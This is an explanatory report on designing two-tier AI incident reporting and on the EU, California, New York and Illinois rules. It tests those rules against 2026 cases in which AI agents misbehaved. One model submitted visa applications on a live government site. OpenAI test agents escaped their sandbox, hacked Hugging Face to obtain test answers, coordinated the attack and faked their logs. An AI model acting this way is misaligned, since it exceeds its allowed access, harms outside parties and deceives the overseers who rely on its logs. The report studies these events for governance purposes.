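# Two-tier AI incident reporting: serious harms to regulators, near-misses to confidential channels

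## What a two-tier regime is and why it has two tiers

A two-tier regime for AI incidents has two reporting channels with different rules. In the mandatory tier, a company must report certain serious events to a public authority, in its own name and by a deadline, and the authority can investigate and punish. In the confidential tier, companies or their staff report near-misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, to a body that keeps their identities confidential and uses the reports to identify problems across the industry. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, gave an early and full description of this design in *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report on medical error released in late 1999. AI law has so far created mostly the mandatory tier. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require reporting, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in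 AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for collecting near-misses.

A case from 2026 shows how the sorting works. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was testing a model on filling out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

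Under a two-tier regime, this account would go to the confidential tier. The engineers who noticed the applications would describe the model's instructions, what it did when the page failed, and why the test setup let it reach the real site. The custodian, the body that receives and analyses such reports, would phone them with questions, remove the company's name, and warn other developers that an agent whose practice site goes down may look for the real one.

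Suppose instead that the practice copy had imitated a water utility's control panel, and the model had found the real panel and cut off a hospital's water, and a patient had died. The fault in the model and the test setup would be the same, but the company would now owe the authority a report under its own name. The authority might open an investigation, and the family's lawyers might get to read what the company wrote.

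### The terms

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sorts reportable matters by how close they have come to harm. A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities in a system that enables it to cause harm. In the visa case, that would be the model's readiness to find another route when the intended one fails. When a developer exposes the hazard to a setting where it could do damage, such as the open internet, the result is called a situation. Hazards and situations are states of affairs that a developer finds by testing. A near-miss is an event in which the model did something that could have led to harm but did not, generally because of circumstances outside the system's control. If harm does follow, it is called a harm event.

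A mandatory tier covers only some harm events, and the threshold is the legal test that decides which ones. The EU AI Act calls events that meet its threshold serious incidents and defines them by outcomes such as death or serious damage to health. California, New York and Illinois call events that meet theirs critical safety incidents. A sub-threshold incident did some harm, but too little or of the wrong kind to meet the threshold.

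The boundary between a near-miss and a small harm is not always clear. If a State Department clerk lost an afternoon to deleting the 20 applications, the event could be classed as either. Sidhu and colleagues list this boundary among the field's open problems, and existing definitions disagree about whether near-misses are incidents at all. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, counts them, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The distinction matters less in a two-tier regime, since near-misses and sub-threshold incidents can both go to the confidential tier. It still matters because a sub-threshold incident may have a victim, who has a claim to know what happened that nobody has after a near-miss.

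A report is *confidential* when a trusted recipient knows who sent it but doesn't reveal it, and *anonymous* when only the sender knows. Confidentiality allows a follow-up call, which is one reason to prefer it even though anonymity sounds safer for the reporter. NASA's aviation reporting system does not accept anonymous reports, and its staff remove names only after they have asked their questions, a step called *de-identification*.

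A mandatory scheme can impose civil or criminal penalties for failing to report, while a voluntary one generally imposes none. Whether reporting is mandatory is a separate choice from whether reports are public. An Institute of Medicine survey of US state programmes for reporting hospital injuries found that Florida collected reports from hospitals but was barred by law from releasing any hospital's identity. A legislature could likewise make near-miss reports mandatory and keep them confidential.

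### Why one channel serves both purposes badly

To hold a company accountable for an incident, a regulator has to know which company was involved and has to make reporting mandatory. Learning from incidents, such as finding out why agents leave their test environments, depends on embarrassing details from people who could have kept quiet. Wei and Heim call these two goals accountability and learning, and write that systems serving both are rare in practice because the goals tend to call for opposite designs. Their example is a voluntary scheme whose reports go straight to an agency that can fine the sender, so the risk of a fine discourages people from reporting.

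Making reporting mandatory does not fix this. The Institute of Medicine observed that states could require hospitals to report serious adverse events partly because such events are easy to identify and hard to conceal. Near-misses are harder to identify and easier to conceal because they injure no one and often leave no trace outside the company's own logs. A company that doesn't report one is therefore unlikely to be found out, while reporting creates a record that the company knew of the problem.

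How much that silence matters depends on how much there is to learn from incidents below the threshold. In medicine, there is a great deal. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and a separate estimate that near-misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. They say that if the proportions are similar for AI, its near-misses are similarly valuable. No count of AI incidents yet shows whether the proportions are similar.

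Fear of lawsuits may discourage reporting. In one cited survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if the law kept those reports out of lawsuits, though their conduct may differ from their stated intentions. There is somewhat stronger evidence that mandatory reporting serves its own purpose. A study of laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the duty to report deterred careless practices.

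Removing the threat of punishment is evidently not enough to get people to report. Doctors in the United States voluntarily report adverse drug reactions to the Food and Drug Administration, which has no power to discipline them, yet the Institute of Medicine found that people familiar with the system still believed doctors underreported. Reporters also want to see that somebody reads their reports and acts on them.

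Near-misses and harm events often go through the same system, as Wei and Heim acknowledge. In European aviation, Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting schemes with compulsory de-identification and a "just culture" principle that shields staff from punishment for honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, cites this regulation and suggests a similar approach for the AI Act's reporting duties. The case for separate rules is therefore strong, but the case for wholly separate institutions needs further support and depends chiefly on whether reporters trust the rules.

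### The proposal from medicine

The Institute of Medicine's committee started with state programmes that already required hospitals to report injuries. It interviewed officials in 13 states and found that the programmes could respond to individual cases by inspecting a hospital or ordering it to correct a problem. These accountability programmes produced little learning, however, because few of them pooled their reports or looked for trends. The officials blamed limited budgets and poor data, so the finding does not show that fear of punishment caused the lack of learning.

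The committee proposed dividing reports by severity. In a nationwide mandatory system, state governments would collect standardised information on adverse events that led to death or serious harm, first from hospitals and later from other care providers. The public would see the results. The committee wanted this mandatory tier to be narrow, reasoning that a report is useful only if someone analyses it and follows it up, and that analysis is the expensive part. Lesser injuries and near-misses would go to voluntary, confidential systems, and the two kinds of system "should be operated separately".

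The committee disagreed about confidentiality. Some members wanted to protect every report because fear of litigation kept errors hidden. Others argued that the public has a right to know and that liability is a legitimate way to hold people responsible. As a compromise, the committee proposed a different rule for each tier. Courts could obtain reports of serious harm, but Congress would be asked to pass a law protecting reports of lesser events.

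Two qualifications made the bargain easier to defend. First, a mandatory report should not be released until it had been investigated, since the investigation might find that no error had occurred. Second, the protection covered only the report itself. The Institute of Medicine noted that an injured patient could still seek the same information by other routes, but without the reporting system's help.

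The committee considered a national voluntary system on the aviation model, however, and decided against it. Several medication-error schemes already existed. A universal scheme might receive more reports than it could handle, and no single group of analysts was likely to understand surgery, equipment faults and home care equally well. The committee thought smaller specialised schemes, or a rotating sample of well-trained hospitals, might do better, and that a large investment was premature until someone had compared the options. So even the founding document proposed a national design for the mandatory tier but only encouragement, evaluation and pilot projects for the confidential tier. AI legislators have ended up with a similar imbalance.

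### From hospitals to AI models

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, extended this approach to AI. It proposed three channels under one national framework. Organisations would have to report incidents that the law covers. Individuals and groups could voluntarily report incidents outside its scope. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog organisations could report through a separate citizen channel. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases.

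Dixon and Frase argued that no reporting channel is sufficient on its own. Mandatory reporting misses whatever the legislature did not foresee. Voluntary reporting in health care had left gaps and produced data that nobody could compare, and citizen reports depend on what reaches the press. But their paper describes an AI incident as an event in which someone suffered harm. Their voluntary channel is meant to widen coverage and does not promise confidentiality, so it would offer little reassurance to an engineer who wanted to report a near-miss.

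*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, also recommended a hybrid, combining mandatory reporting by developers with voluntary reporting by users. It advised starting with a narrow set of reportable harms, because over-inclusive criteria elsewhere had made important reports hard to find. "Hybrid" therefore has several meanings. Dixon and Frase divide reports by the reach of the law, Bommasani and colleagues by who is reporting, and the Institute of Medicine by how bad the outcome was. A regime is two-tier only if it divides reports by severity and keeps the less severe ones confidential.

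Wei and Heim offer a way to keep track of such differences. They reviewed nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, and derived seven dimensions that the designers of any incident reporting system must decide on. The right-hand columns below apply these dimensions to a typical two-tier regime.

| Dimension | Options | Mandatory tier | Confidential tier |
|---|---|---|---|
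| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Accountability | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Company to regulator | Company or employee to custodian |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Those the statute lists | Often a wider range |
| Closeness to harm | Hazard; situation; near-miss; harm event | Mainly serious harm events | Near-misses and sub-threshold incidents |
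| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Mandatory | Usually voluntary |
| Identity of reporter | Open; confidential; anonymous | Open or confidential | Confidential, then de-identified |
| Action after a report | Sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | Audit and regulatory action | Sharing of lessons |

Wei and Heim coded 30 articles on AI incident reporting against these dimensions, and only three addressed all seven. Twenty-one did not address whether reporters would be anonymous, and 18 did not address whether reporting would be compulsory. The difference between the tiers depends on those two choices, so much of the apparent support for "incident reporting" was for an unspecified system. Wei and Heim also doubt that aviation's voluntary model will carry over easily, since AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information about their models.

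By late 2026 the gap had practical consequences. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials judged even OpenAI agents' breach of the AI company Hugging Face to fall below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe companies deciding for themselves how, when and what to report. Hoefer reports that after the visa episode a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a process. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary international pilot that would cover near-misses as well as failures but had no timetable (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026).

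### The order of decisions

Bommasani and colleagues reduce the design of a reporting system to four specifications: the events, the information about them, who reports, and who receives the reports. A confidential tier adds several more, and the early choices restrict the later ones. The threshold for reporting serious harms comes first, because the confidential tier has to catch whatever it leaves out. Then the designer must decide whether to collect near-misses by invitation, by legal duty or through periodic returns. That choice determines how far the scheme depends on trust, and so who can plausibly act as custodian; an agency with the power to fine, for example, is poorly suited to running a voluntary scheme.

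After choosing a custodian, the designer has to decide what information may pass between the two files, and especially what happens when a supposed near-miss turns out to have hurt someone. The designer must then address public-records law, because a records request could otherwise undo the promise of confidentiality. After that, the designer has to decide what to publish and how soon.

Evaluating whether the regime works is the last step in the sequence, but the designer needs to plan for it from the start. The number of reports is a poor guide. Colorado's mandatory hospital reporting programme received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later, but that increase doesn't show that the state's hospitals had become more dangerous.

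## What the mandatory tier requires today

As of December 2026, two mandatory reporting duties apply to AI developers in practice. The EU's covers makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and California's covers companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Another EU duty, for high-risk systems, began in August but applies to almost nobody yet. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out of a test environment.

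### The European harm list

The EU's duties all rest on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left that definition alone, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

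- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define "incident" by itself, and it creates no duty to report incidents that aren't serious. In September 2025 the European Commission published its interpretation of the list, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, for public comment. Under the draft, a malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even when a person made the final decision. If a doctor harms a patient by relying on a system's misreading of a scan, the provider would have to report it. The draft would exclude harm caused by a user's own incorrect and unexpected use of the system.

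The threshold for health is fairly low, since a condition that puts someone in hospital or prolongs a patient's stay is enough. The threshold for infrastructure is much higher because the disruption has to be irreversible. The Commission's examples include contaminated water, records that cannot be reconstructed, and a substation that would take years to replace. A power cut that engineers fix in an afternoon would not qualify as a disruption of infrastructure, however many homes it affected, though a death during the cut would qualify separately. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has a lower threshold because it also covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption. An electricity company could therefore have to report an event under NIS2 that the supplier of its AI system does not have to report under the AI Act.

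For fundamental rights, the Act omits the word "serious", but the Commission proposes to interpret it as if the word were there. Only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale would be reportable, such as a recruitment system that excludes applicants by ethnicity. The Commission reasons that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that require no action. But the draft is not consistent. Its examples of indirect harm include one person who is refused a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged them, and it's hard to see how that meets a large-scale test.

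Harm to property has its own yardstick. The damage has to impair the property's intended use and should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

None of these readings is binding yet. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), offers only the draft and a reporting template, and no final version appears to have followed. The draft is also incomplete, with bracketed dots in place of some examples.

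### High-risk systems under Article 73

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those used in hiring and credit, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. This authority is the national body that enforces product rules.

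The provider must report an incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to 2 days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that affects people in several member states. A provider that doesn't yet have the facts should send an incomplete report on time and add to it later. If nobody can tell within two days whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible, the Commission expects an initial report anyway.

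Under the Commission's draft, a widespread infringement must also qualify as a serious incident before the two-day limit applies. An event that caused no harm therefore can't enter the mandatory tier as a widespread infringement, even though the definition of that term includes conduct that is only *likely* to harm people's collective interests.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, such as by overwriting log files or switching off monitoring tools. For AI in medical devices, providers must report only breaches of fundamental rights, since device law has its own reporting rules for injuries.

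The Digital Omnibus has probably delayed Article 73 in practice, though it did not formally postpone it. Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter and keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

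However, Article 6, the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. Until Article 6 applies, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense and so nothing to report. This is an inference from the structure of the Act, and an authority might contest it, but the wording favours the provider. The postponement also covers Section 3, which includes the duty of businesses that use a high-risk system to tell its provider about serious incidents.

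Some systems will stay outside the mandatory tier for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will apply to Annex III systems already on the market in December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The Omnibus also removed industrial machinery from Article 73's direct scope, and the Commission must add equivalent duties to machinery law that apply by August 2028.

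When the high-risk rules take effect, some reports will go to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. These are reports about high-risk systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, and about those inside very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office must promptly forward the information to the authority in the provider's member state. National authorities remain responsible for certain systems built on a company's own model, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts.

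### General-purpose models under Article 55

Article 55(1)(c) is therefore the part of the EU's mandatory tier that applies today. Since 2 August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. Providers report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

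"Without undue delay" is not a number of days. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, supplied the numbers in a chapter on safety and security. Companies choose whether to sign the Code. Those that do can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, although the Omnibus notes that it creates no legal presumption in their favour. The law firm act legal summarises the limits in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*:

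- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

For deaths and infrastructure incidents, a reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough to require a report. After the initial report, the company must send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. It may report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest. It must keep the records for at least five years.

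The first report has seven items: the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any recommendation to the authorities. The company fills these in to the best of its knowledge and notes what is missing. It later adds a root cause analysis, which covers the inputs, the outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. It also adds any connected pattern from its monitoring, and the Code explicitly mentions near-misses in this item. But the company must provide these data only as part of a report on a serious incident, so a developer that has had near-misses but no serious incident does not have to report them under this rule.

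According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must also monitor press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents to them. A model's developer often learns of harm from someone else. For example, a hospital that uses a chatbot built on the model may know about an injury months before the developer does.

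The five-day category for cybersecurity breaches goes beyond the Act, since Article 3(49) doesn't mention them. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that the theft of model weights is not a serious incident until it leads to one of the listed harms. The Commission takes the opposite view in its guidelines on general-purpose models, but Fischer and Presta point out that they are not binding. Whether a company must report a break-in by an AI agent when nobody is hurt depends on which view is correct.

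The Act also may not cover accidents during pre-market testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. In the earlier example, an agent mistook a real water utility's control panel for a practice copy and cut off a hospital's water. If the developer was testing an unreleased model, its lawyers could argue that the Act does not apply. A regulator would answer that the test stopped being a laboratory exercise when the agent reached the real panel. The Act's text does not settle whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing.

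The AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, when Article 101 became applicable, a year after the duty to report. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For high-risk systems, the Act's main list of finable breaches does not include Article 73, and member states set the penalty for most providers. The Omnibus closed this gap for systems under the AI Office by making a breach of any applicable provision finable on the same scale. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to make a company submit to an investigation or hand over information.

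The Commission has also tried to make reporting less frightening by stating in its template for general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Lawyers at act legal compare this with EU data-protection law, where notifying a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but they say it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold. The Commission's statement is weaker than a safe harbour because it includes no promise of reduced fines.

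### California's SB 53

California's law applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the EU's figure, and it includes later fine-tuning. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer must report every *critical safety incident* involving its frontier models to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). There are four kinds:

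- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

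Half of the list depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

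These definitions leave out some large events. Suppose an agent, acting alone, wrecks the computer systems of several companies and causes $900 million in damage but no injuries. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control both require a death or bodily injury. The only remaining category is a materialised catastrophic risk, and the damage is below its $1 billion threshold. A lawyer could argue that the event still qualifies because the law describes a *risk* of a billion-dollar loss, which can materialise as a smaller loss. But the developer, who makes the first decision about whether the event qualifies, would have a good case for the stricter reading that the loss itself must reach the threshold.

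Deception is the only category that requires no harm, but its conditions exclude some incidents. A model concealing its actions doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to see whether it would. Concealment during an ordinary coding job must be reported only if the developer concludes that it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and two companies could disagree about that in good faith after reading the same log.

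The developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police or a public safety agency instead of Cal OES. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, and an escaped model that is about to hurt someone does not meet the loss-of-control category until it does so. The rule therefore mostly helps prevent further harm after someone has already been hurt. Deception is an exception because it can qualify as an incident before anyone is injured.

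A company could comply with a half-page report. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to, and the law requires no root cause analysis or plan for correction. Because the report must address internal use, California's law clearly covers models the public cannot yet use, but it is unclear whether the EU's rules do. Large developers also send Cal OES regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

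Members of the public can report too. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. It can forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Every frontier developer must report, but the penalty clause covers only *large* frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law states no fine for a smaller developer that fails to report. For a large developer, each fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so whether it deters anyone probably depends more on publicity than on the money.

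A developer may be able to satisfy California's reporting rules by reporting to the federal government instead. Cal OES can designate a federal law or guidance document that aims at catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated law or document then counts as complying with California's rules as long as it meets the federal standards, which need not require any report to California.

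As of 30 November 2026, Fischer and Presta still described SB 53 as having the same 15-day and 24-hour limits and called its definition of a critical safety incident narrow.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it, and the amending bill followed in January, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She signed that bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

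The rewrite brought New York's definitions close to California's. New York's deception category, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), has the same conditions as SB 53's. New York also requires reports of imminent danger to life within 24 hours, as California does. The four items in a New York incident report, as listed by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, are the same as California's.

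New York's Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and may require them to report with less certainty. When Hochul signed the Act, Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that companies would have to report an incident once they reasonably believed one had occurred, while California required a report only when one definitely had. The sponsor's statement in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* makes the same claim. Both accounts predate the March amendments, so a developer should check the trigger against the final text.

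What starts the reporting deadline can matter more than how long the deadline is. After an agent escapes, the company may spend weeks reconstructing what the agent did. If the deadline runs only from when the company is sure, a slow investigation can legally delay the report. A reasonable-belief standard requires the company to report while it is still investigating, and some of those early reports will turn out to be wrong.

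New York has also created an office for this work within the Department of Financial Services. The office can issue rules and is funded by fees on developers. The attorney general enforces the Act in court, and private citizens cannot sue under it. At the signing, the governor's office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that it has the same 72-hour window as New York's law and essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's. A company that operates in all three states will therefore apply one test for whether an event counts, and in practice will have to meet the shortest of the three deadlines.

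Elsewhere, a company may not have an obvious place to report an incident. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare health scheme, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer, including the EU. It found that duties to report incidents mostly come from older regulatory regimes and apply to businesses that use AI, seldom to those that build the models.

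### The rules compared

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55(1)(c) and the Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Applicable since August 2026, but the high-risk classification starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Applicable since August 2025; signing the Code is voluntary | In force | In force from the start of 2027 |
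| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Recipient | National authority; AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Cal OES | New York: office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Reportable events | The harms in Article 3(49) | The same harms; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Nearly the same four kinds |
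| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringements | No undue delay; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; in New York, 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Content | First report may be incomplete; investigation and corrective action follow | Under the Code, seven items at first and nine in the end | Four items | New York: the same four items |
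| Maximum penalty | Set by member states; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for systems under the AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation, large developers only | New York: $1 million, then $3 million |

The deadlines range from one to 15 days, but the choice of what triggers them matters more. Every outcome in the EU's definition is a harm that has already occurred, and so are three of the four state categories. If the hospital in the example had brought in bottled water in time and the utility had restored the supply, nobody would have died or suffered serious harm, and the disruption would have been reversible. The developer would probably not have had to report the incident under any of these laws, even though the agent had done the same thing. The exceptions are the Code's cybersecurity category and the states' deception category, but the first depends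 on a voluntary commitment and the second on the developer's own judgement of catastrophic risk.

One advantage of a harm test is that outsiders can verify a death or a hospital admission, so a company that hides one risks exposure. A test based on what *might* have happened would give companies more room to argue and regulators more reports to read. But a harm test also makes the duty to report depend partly on luck, and it treats each event separately. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and co-authors, who compared SB 53 with the EU Act and found no duty to report near-misses, no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are individually too small to report, and no way to escalate an event on the grounds that the harm it threatened would be irreversible.

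Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's legal definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

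## Testing the threshold on the AI agent breaches of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach is the most thorough test so far of the mandatory tier's thresholds. California officials said their law did not require a report. OpenAI did notify the EU regulator, and lawyers still disagree about whether it had to.

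### The breach

According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computer systems so that it could measure how well they could hack. It had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the open internet except one internal service, but the agents escaped. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and others on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in to get them, apparently without any human telling them to.

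The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, told law enforcement, and published a notice on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions.

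Later findings made the episode look worse. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate, reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days ending on 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

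The known damage was modest. Nobody was hurt, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), a second entry in the monitor, says the agents stole no customer data.

### The deception category, element by element

Because the breach injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, only the deception category in the three state laws could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the legal research organisation LawAI, applied this category to the breach within days of OpenAI's announcement.

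To meet the threshold, a model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. On another reading, they used every available means to solve the task and hid nothing. Arnold and Llerena could not choose between these readings in July because there was no public information on whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions. The faked logs make deception much easier to establish, but METR and Redwood published that finding about three weeks after the latest possible deadline for a 15-day report. OpenAI had its own logs and may have known sooner.

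The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit that specific behaviour. This exclusion is narrower than KQED's description, which said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI wanted to see its models hack a prepared target, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company. They therefore considered this element arguably satisfied. OpenAI could reply that rule-breaking was part of what it was testing, because it had removed the safeguards and told the models to attack.

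Arnold and Llerena thought the last element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking ability raises the stakes of what an agent might do, but so do most model improvements. The losses at Hugging Face were also far smaller than the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the law's definition. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and these agents did both. The law also sets no baseline for measuring the increase, so a developer that had already rated its model as very dangerous could argue that the breach revealed no increase.

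An event is reportable only if all three elements hold. Suppose a company's lawyers give each element a 75% chance of holding. If the elements are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. The lawyers could therefore think each element more likely than not and still correctly advise that the event is probably not reportable. If they give the risk element only a 40% chance, the combined chance falls to about 23%.

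An investigation would replace these guesses with facts, but the report is supposed to come first. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that incident reporting exists to produce such information, so a law should not require a company to have it before reporting. A reasonable-belief trigger like the one New York announced would solve part of the problem. An engineer who finds a faked log could reasonably believe that a model has deceived the company long before anyone proves it. The trigger would help less with "materially increased", because the doubt there is about what the words mean.

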